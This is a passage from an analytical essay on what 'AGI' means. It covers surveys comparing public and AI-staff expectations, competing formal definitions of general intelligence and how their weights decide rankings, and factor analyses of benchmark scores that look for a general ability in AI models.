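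The size of the gap is approximate. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. The staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. If the "don't know" answers had counted as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the public's 39% would have been between 31% and 34%. In a repeat survey in September, the public's figure rose to 44%. Neither figure comes close to removing the gap.

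On average, employed US adults expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their working time by 2030, while the staff expected 75%. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Park reports the researchers' interpretation that the groups have different experience of what AI can do but don't seem to have different theories of the labour market. The groups' answers about time support this. Sacher and colleagues found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work, but 59% of the staff, said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI.

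The same could be true of intelligence, with both groups reasoning alike from different experience. The surveys can't confirm this, because nobody asked the respondents what they thought intelligence was. The groups also don't match the two camps exactly, since most of the public aren't skeptics. The staff may be more optimistic because they have seen unreleased models, because optimists apply to work at AI companies, or because they will profit if they are right. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found the public and experts far apart in their enthusiasm and predictions. Pew doesn't sell AI, so the fact that an AI company ran the other surveys doesn't fully explain the gap.

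Experts also disagree among themselves. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. We can't tell from their answers whether they were realists or pluralists, since a realist may well think that scaling is the wrong way to build the one capacity that matters. They were also judging the methods of early 2025, before AI's largest successes in mathematics.

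A person could consistently belong to both the AAAI's 76% majority and Anthropic's 91% majority. A Nobel-level discovery is a single feat, and a system might make one and still fall far short of AGI. The two answers conflict only if anything capable of such a discovery must be able to do nearly everything else, which is the human-template assumption.

The stakes differ too. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a company's software in 2% of its attempts. An auditor who has to certify that the software is safe would call the model useless. A security chief might call it terrifying, because an attacker who runs it 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Both are right. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory", and plenty of people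 who seem to disagree about AI may simply be focusing on different things, some on its daily use and others on its trajectory.

### Which version of the thesis survives?

The claim that both camps share a folk theory could mean that they use the same word, that they believe the same three assumptions, or that particular arguments on both sides depend on those assumptions.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun said after his exchange with Hassabis that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, since he objects to calling human-level intelligence "general". But even if they agreed on the wording, they would still disagree about language models, which LeCun thinks are a dead end, whereas Hassabis expects models of this kind to be a major part of AGI.

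If the thesis is a claim about what people believe, it is false of the camps as a whole. Bender and LeCun reject the unity assumption, and Mitchell now rejects the human template. Hassabis comes closest to holding the full folk theory, but even he doesn't apply the human template to today's models, since he often remarks on how uneven they are. The thesis may be truer of the general public, but nobody seems to have tested that. Oldenburg and colleagues are right that leading researchers hold opposed views of intelligence, but that disagreement doesn't neatly match the split between the camps.

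Some arguments on both sides depend on the folk theory. Enthusiasts need it to argue that narrow AI is a step toward superintelligence, and skeptics need it to argue that a system fooled by doctored photographs doesn't really recognize anything. The same person can make arguments that depend on the theory and arguments that don't. Marcus's argument from adversarial images relies on the human template, but his complaint that language models are unreliable does not.

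## How do definitions of AGI build the picture in?

People can also bring the folk theory into an argument through their definition of AGI, without stating it as an assumption. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties.

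Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, and how well a system must do them. The three assumptions usually enter through these decisions, often as numbers that look like technical details.

### A score for every possible agent

The most ambitious definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

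Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)  (summed over every environment μ)

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, a program or an ant. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions and sends it rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments have a low K.

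Legg and Hutter couldn't count all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They chose weights that halve with each extra bit in an environment's description, so an environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description gets about one millionth. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. A test that gives simple environments more weight will, on average, reward agents that reason this way.

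On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

The formula incorporates the single-scale assumption by giving every possible agent a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't use humans as the template for intelligence. It also doesn't require the unity assumption, because an agent with a separate trick for each environment gets the same score as a single general learner if both earn the same rewards.

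The weakness is in K, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They reply that the choice hardly matters, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program. Switching machines therefore lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. This adds little to a long program, but the weights are powers of two, so 20 extra bits divide a weight by about a million.

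Suppose one agent is perfect in a maze and useless at cards, and another is perfect at cards and useless in a maze. If the maze takes 10 bits to describe and the card game takes 20, the maze expert scores about 1,000 times as much from these two environments. On a machine with a built-in command for dealing cards, the card game might take 5 bits and the maze 15, and then the card expert scores about 1,000 times as much.

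Hutter himself later proved, with Leike, that for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine gives it almost the highest score available (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015). Even an agent that does nothing can score near the maximum. For example, in one possible environment, the agent's first action decides whether it gets the maximum reward forever or none at all. If a reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, any agent that happens to choose the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. AIXI, the theoretical agent that is supposed to be the most intelligent possible, can also score close to the minimum.

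Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective. They accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and a defender could ask for a natural one, but nobody has found a good way to say which machines are natural. One could allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. So even the most determined attempt to define a single scale for all minds leaves their order on that scale to whoever picks the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is a more basic objection.

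### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. On this view, a program that masters a game after 100 rounds is more intelligent than one that reaches the same level after 10 million, if they started with the same knowledge. This avoids a problem with testing skill alone, since developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data.

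Bennett (2025), in _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, argues that Chollet's measure descends from Legg and Hutter's and has the same flaw, since both depend on program length. More broadly, he argues that nobody can judge software apart from the machinery that connects it to the world. Chollet avoids claiming universality by limiting the tasks to the range that people face, but he still keeps one capacity and one scale within that range.

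Efficiency also depends on which resource is counted, such as data, time, computing power or risky actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest benchmark in Chollet's series, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline. A system that thinks for an hour before each of 20 moves therefore beats one that makes 25 moves in a minute.

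Early in 2026, the best models could barely play ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to AGI Society. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% illustrates Bennett's complaint. Both scores are genuine, but anyone who wants to call one of them Astra's intelligence first has to decide how much of the harness counts as part of Astra.

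Astra is thus more efficient than most people when the test counts actions, but it may well be less efficient if the test counts data. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, denies that today's systems are general, partly because they have to read the whole internet. He says a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than we do.

ARC Prize warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a reason: the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Astra's other results suggest that this worry is sound. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows.

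### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition relies less on the folk theory than it seems to. It doesn't require a single underlying capacity, and the plural "systems" would allow a thousand specialists that together cover most jobs. The tasks and the standard come from humans, but the abilities don't have to occur together as they do in humans.

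If AGI means outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", the labour market determines how much each task counts. Childcare counts when a nanny is paid to do it, but not when parents raise their own children. "Most" could mean most occupations, hours or wages, and these can give different answers. For example, if AI outperforms people only in well-paid office jobs that account for 40% of hours and 60% of wages, it has reached AGI by wages but not by hours.

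The weight of each task also changes. If AI translates documents almost for free, spending on translation may collapse, leaving it a smaller share of economically valuable work. An AI could get better at everything it does and still fall short of "most" because the remaining paid work is mostly plumbing and nursing. This definition is useful for thinking about employment, but it is a poor guide to what kind of mind a machine has.

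### From a ladder to a grid

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, replaced the single line with a grid of breadth and performance. Performance rises from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an expert system does at least as well as 90% of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT at the time as emerging AGI.

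Separating breadth from performance is a clear improvement. Agüera y Arcas, who had declared in 2023 that AGI had been achieved, makes the same distinction in his interview with Musser. He says pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He also rejects part of the human template. People can lose language through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics, but he doesn't think language is so cleanly separate from other abilities in language models, where mastering it makes everything else possible.

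The grid still needs a rule for how many tasks a system must do well to reach a level. Suppose one system reaches the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and the 20th on the rest, while another reaches the 60th on all ten. If a level requires six tasks, the first system is a virtuoso and the second is competent. If it requires nine, the second is still competent but the first falls below that level. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a test with a similar rule, in which success at eight out of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Under that rule, it doesn't matter which two tasks the system fails.

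Percentiles again measure AI against people. They work only where people's skill varies, and moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile may be a tiny step in one task and a huge one in another. Google DeepMind has since moved closer to a capability profile, a list of separate levels that are not added together. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes how the company now also divides AGI into ten cognitive dimensions for testing. But Legg, who helped write *Levels of AGI*, still used the older language in December 2025, when he said that "minimal AGI" could arrive by 2028.

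### Ten human abilities at ten percent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. Its 33 co-authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer and a leading voice on the dangers of AI. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard classification in human intelligence testing, and gives each one 10% of the total score.

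| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for storage mean that neither model could keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores for only these two models.

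Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject the unity assumption and describe human cognition as a complex architecture of many abilities. But they still use human cognition to decide which abilities to list, how to group them, and where to cap the score. GPT-5 already had the full 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher.

Psychologists drew up the list using factor analysis, which misses any ability that everyone has to the same degree. The list may therefore omit some things that all people can do and machines can't.

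The template also affects how Hendrycks and colleagues judge workarounds. Current models make up for poor long-term memory by rereading huge amounts of text, and for unreliable recall by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down on projects lasting days or weeks, which anyone can test. Without that argument, they would be objecting only that people do it differently, which assumes the human template.

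### How weights decide the winner

Weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice, even though it sounds neutral. With equal weights, GPT-5 scores 57 and Steady, an imaginary rival that gets half marks on every ability, scores 50.

Now suppose a company wants an assistant that will work on the same project for months. Memory matters most to it, so it gives working memory, storage and retrieval 20% each and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining seven abilities. GPT-5 has 40%, 0% and 40% of full marks on the three memory abilities, which gives it 16 points. It averages 70% on the other seven, which adds 28. With only the weights changed, GPT-5 now totals 44 and ranks below Steady, which still has 50.

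Weights can't reverse every comparison. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But when each system is better than the other at something, the choice of weights can decide which one ranks higher.

Leaving an ability out of a definition gives it a weight of zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory of human intelligence, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensory and motor skill half the total score. Under that weighting, a chatbot with perfect marks for reasoning and no body gets 50%.

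The choice to average the scores also affects the result. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets great knowledge make up for having no memory. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so that a single zero makes the total zero. Fourati combines a range of such rules, from the ordinary average to ones that lower the total sharply for any weak score. On nearly the same scores, this method lowers GPT-5 from 57% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. But it also has hidden settings. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that one zero doesn't make the total zero, and a number ten thousand times larger would multiply GPT-5's geometric mean by 2.5.

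Fourati argues partly that people with extremely uneven abilities tend to function badly. This applies human evidence to machines, so it relies on the human-template assumption again. Fourati's better argument is that many jobs have bottlenecks. An assistant that forgets every instruction overnight is not much use on a long project, however much it knows. But different jobs have different bottlenecks, so this argument supports separate scores for different jobs more than a stricter universal score.

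Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable, warn that the total could mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. But their abstract gives only the totals.

| Definition | One capacity? | One scale? | What people determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Not required | Yes, for all possible agents | Nothing, officially |
| Chollet | Yes, a capacity to learn | Yes, within the human range | The range of tasks |
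| OpenAI's charter | Not required | Only a pass mark | The tasks, their weights and the pass mark |
| *Levels of AGI* | Not required | Two, breadth and performance | The performance levels |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rejected | In the total, but not in the profile | The abilities and the ceiling |

### LeCun against Hassabis

All but one of these definitions take people as the model of generality or as the standard. LeCun attacked that premise on a podcast in December 2025, saying "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argues that people's sense of being general is an illusion. He says people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

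Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that people could learn anything computable, "given enough time and memory", because human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised general-purpose computers. He added that it is amazing that people who evolved to hunt and gather could invent chess, let alone science and the 747.

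The chess argument is weak because generality is about how many things we can do, and losing to machines shows only that we play chess less well than they do. People can still multiply, even though a pocket calculator does it better than any of them.

LeCun has a stronger argument, which he and three co-authors develop in a later paper. The number of possible problems is vast, and people can handle only a tiny fraction of them. For example, a machine might have 30 switches and a light, with a rule that determines which settings turn the light on. There are about a billion settings, and most possible rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn such a rule is to memorise about a billion answers, which no person could do. This shows that people aren't universal, but not that they are unusually specialised, because any computer with too little memory would fail as well.

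Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite fault, because it makes generality too easy. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computer program by hand. A home computer from the 1980s can do the same if someone keeps adding memory, but nobody thinks this is the kind of generality AI companies are spending billions to build. Carrying out a program is also much easier than discovering one. A learner could in principle try every program until one fits the data, but there are about 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Considering only what a system could learn "given enough time" therefore leaves out nearly everything that makes one learner more intelligent than another.

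His remark about chess and the 747 is better evidence, because it concerns what people have actually done with ordinary brains. LeCun and his co-authors say that we adapt well only within the range of tasks we evolved to address. Either that range includes quantum physics and aircraft design, in which case calling people specialised doesn't mean much, or people can adapt well beyond it.

So Hassabis is right that "general" need not mean "universal", but his own definition still comes close to universality. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that people have a very wide range of abilities by the standards of other animals, with large gaps that we seldom notice. This makes a human standard reasonable for some purposes, but it doesn't make the human range a natural unit of generality.

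### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Two months later the same paper proposed replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) defines an SAI as a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. The measure is how quickly the system learns.

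They argue that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing ones fail. They say Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. In their view, definitions based on human abilities or paid work are inconsistent because they call a limited range of abilities or tasks general. They say OpenAI's definition is also impossible to assess, because it would need tests for an ever-growing list of tasks.

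The charge against Legg and Hutter is unfair, because their formula measures intelligence by degree and a system can score 0.4 without being good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter give simple problems more weight, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to their measure. A much better objection is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. The charge of inconsistency is fair but limited, since dropping the word "general" would answer it.

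SAI itself does better on consistency, because it doesn't claim to be general. It is also sensible to measure learning, since nobody can list in advance every skill that a system might need. But it runs into trouble on the other two criteria, and also over which tasks count as useful:

- **Feasibility:** exceeding people at any task they can do is an enormous demand. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that an SAI need only be able to learn each task, and needn't have every skill at once. That helps, but no-free-lunch is a theorem about learning, so the burden falls on the restriction to useful tasks.
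- **Assessment:** if one system learns to cook in an hour and to program in ten, and another does the reverse, which learns faster? Any overall speed needs weights for cooking and programming, so SAI has the same problem as Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.
- **Usefulness:** tasks outside the human range count only if they have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined it, mention economic value and social agreement as candidates, and leave the choice to others. But this choice decides which tasks count.

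SAI also keeps people as the minimum standard, although Goldfeder and colleagues criticise others for aiming at the human level.

Successful generalists are a further problem for Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialists. They write that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry, and point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on protein structure. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which also writes software and browses the web, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, as AGI Society notes. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that many large models are specialised inside, because they send different queries to different internal parts. But if that counts as specialisation, almost any successful generalist will confirm their view, and the view will no longer help anyone decide what to build.

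SAI improves on the folk theory in one respect. It rejects the idea of a single master architecture and treats machines and people as having different, overlapping ranges of ability. But it relies on "utility" without stating how much weight each task gets, whereas the older definitions at least stated their weights or let the market set them.

### Can a vague term still be useful?

Perhaps this asks too much of a definition. A term can give people a direction without having an exact boundary, just as drivers can head for the Alps without knowing exactly where the Alps begin. "AGI" was useful in this way to researchers in 2005 who wanted machines that could do much more than play chess, and they didn't need to agree on exactly what would qualify.

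A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how the vagueness of AGI causes practical problems. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), the arrival of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm that AGI had arrived. Six months later they replaced this condition with fixed dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to the models.

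The comparison with the Alps holds for many vague words, but it works for AGI only if a machine that met one definition would soon meet the others. That would happen if machines' abilities came bundled as they do in people. If their abilities are uneven, machines could meet one definition many years before another. A system might outperform people at most paid work without the memory that Hendrycks and colleagues require, or pass all their tests and still be too expensive to replace many workers.

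Some of the most important abilities may not depend on any of these thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues define two kinds of AI separately from AGI: "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack critical infrastructure. They say either could arrive before or after AGI. However good its definition of AGI, a government that waits for AGI before preparing for these systems could be too late.

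## Do benchmark results show one general ability in AI models?

Only test results can show whether a machine's abilities come as a bundle, even if a definition of AGI assumes that they do. Researchers have tested this with the methods that psychologists use on human tests, treating each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Nearly all of them have found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a pattern called a positive manifold. The general factor that summarises this pattern is usually stronger in AI models than in people. This is the best evidence for the unity assumption about machines, though a general factor in AI models can have causes other than an ability, such as the date a model came out.

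### From a table of scores to components

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Suppose four imaginary models take a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Maths, standardised | Coding, standardised | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −2.68 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.89 |
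| C | 60 | 20 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.89 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.68 | 0 |

1. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Otherwise maths would count for more here simply because its scores are more spread out.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. Here there is one pair, with a correlation of 0.8.
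3. Find the weighted total of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. With two positively correlated benchmarks the weights are always equal, so it amounts to the sum.
4. Find the weighted total that captures most of the remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first component. Here it is maths minus coding.

The squared sums add up to 14.4 and the squared differences to 1.6, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. That is an excellent summary by statistical standards, but it gives B and C the same score even though B is better at coding and C is better at math. Someone choosing between them to write software would need the second component, which accounts for the other 10%.

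A table of real scores has as many components as benchmarks, and even random scores produce a largest component. Researchers therefore often run a parallel analysis, in which they generate many random tables of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than chance usually produces. Some use factor analysis instead of principal component analysis, which sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark and divides up only the variation the benchmarks share. A share of 75% can therefore mean 75% of all the variation in one study and 75% of the shared variation in another.

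### How strong is the general factor?

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published the best-known early study in 2024. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. Their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, as Kearns reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). Krakauer adds that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor achievement, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to solve new problems.

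Later studies mostly report larger shares. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component explains 79% for 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer got 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. The exception is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, in which the first component explains about half the variance.

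These percentages are rough. In Zhu's factor analysis, the general factor explains 74.5% of the common variance when each reasoning setting counts as a separate model, but 90% when each underlying model counts once. Epoch's figure may be lower because its benchmarks are more varied, and include answering questions about videos and operating a computer. The number of factors also depends on the method. Zhu cites one study that found three factors across 29 models, and another that used a looser rule and found eight across 60. In Zhu's own data, only the first component was larger than chance would produce.

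Epoch found a second component, though it was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on it do well at multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

### One number for every model

Epoch condenses these results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method so that they could compare models that had never taken the same benchmark. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

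score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

On a benchmark with α = 1 and D = 1, a model with a capability of 3 scores σ(2), or 88%, and a model with a capability of 0 scores σ(−1), or 27%. Someone who saw only those two scores could calculate that the models are about three units apart. If a third model has taken only a harder benchmark, with α = 1 and D = 3, and scored 73%, its capability must be 4, because σ(1) is 73%. It is therefore four units above the weakest model, even though the two have no test in common.

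Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. The benchmarks can be placed on one scale because some models were tested on several of them. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a gap of three units would represent more than five years of progress. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI now sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

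The formula has only one C for each model, so it can't reveal a second ability. It would rank models from any table of scores, even one in which maths and coding scores were unrelated. The evidence for a general factor is how well the formula fits. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity.

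Like the definitions of AGI, the index has hidden weights. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Newer models are better at nearly everything

Psychologists usually compare people of about the same age. If they tested six-year-olds together with sixteen-year-olds, even shoe size would correlate with arithmetic skill. Studies of AI models often mix "ages" by comparing models released years apart.

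Benchmark scores can correlate strongly just because newer models do better on every benchmark. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate for five years, and the average score on each benchmark rises by 10 points a year. Among models from the same year, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a model that scores above its year's average on one benchmark is no more likely to do so on another. Across all five years, any two benchmarks will still correlate at about 0.8. With ten benchmarks, the first component will account for 82% of the variance, even though the benchmarks share no common ability.

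Researchers can test this explanation by subtracting the score expected for a model's release date from its actual score and analysing the difference. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the general factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. Release date therefore probably accounts for part of the general factor, but much of it remains.

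Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic, harder mathematics and coding:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor rose while every company was simply building larger models, and fell once companies began to specialise and to train models to reason at length. But the drop to 64% in the last period is almost no evidence that the general factor has weakened, because that period has only four models. In Krakauer's simulations, random scores for seven models on four benchmarks produce a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. By the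 last period, the leading models were also near the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation to analyse. The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks between the two middle periods is better evidence, though each of those periods had only seven models.

Krakauer also claims that skills trade off against one another beneath the general factor. Once the first component is removed, the remaining correlations among the five benchmarks average −0.24. But subtracting a common component makes this happen automatically. In the four-model example, what remains of each maths score after subtracting the sum is the exact opposite of what remains of the coding score. Five equally correlated benchmarks would end up at −0.25 even if no skills traded off. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics and PhD-level science still correlate at 0.59, and school arithmetic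 and short programming tasks at 0.53. Subtraction alone wouldn't produce these positive correlations, so there may be smaller families of skills under the general factor.

Shared training data and large budgets, like release dates, can make unrelated skills rise together. Developers train their models on much the same web text, and a developer that gathers more of it gets more chemistry, code and French at once. This resembles Thomson's explanation of g in people, in which every test samples a common pool of small elements. Developers also work on many skills at the same time, since most of their customers want one model for everything. A company with a large budget can buy better training data for law, mathematics and spreadsheets, and so raise its models' scores in all three.

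### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for separately?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely separate work. Developers do all of it because customers want all of the abilities.

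The history of AI has examples of both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, but they soon overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but its skill at mathematics may have come from either coding or further training in mathematics, so this doesn't settle the matter. Epoch gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be wasteful if one ability governed everything. But such data might also improve other skills.

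A controlled experiment would be much better evidence than any table of scores. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one further on accountancy alone, and test both on accountancy, chemistry, chess and poetry. In the deep world, the trained copy would improve at all four, while in the contingent world it would improve only at accountancy. Large gains in accountancy with small ones in chemistry would show how much the training carries over to other subjects.

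Outsiders can't easily run this experiment on the leading models, but they can look for a test unlike anything in the training data and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. However, Epoch points out that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models saw in training, and that tests leading models fail get more attention, so failures may seem more common than they are.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles that involve working out the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern. The scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. That looks like an ability outside the general factor, but with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The study also tested keeping track of hidden objects and adapting to changing rules. The models' combined score on all the study's tests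 had a correlation of 0.86 with the same benchmark average.

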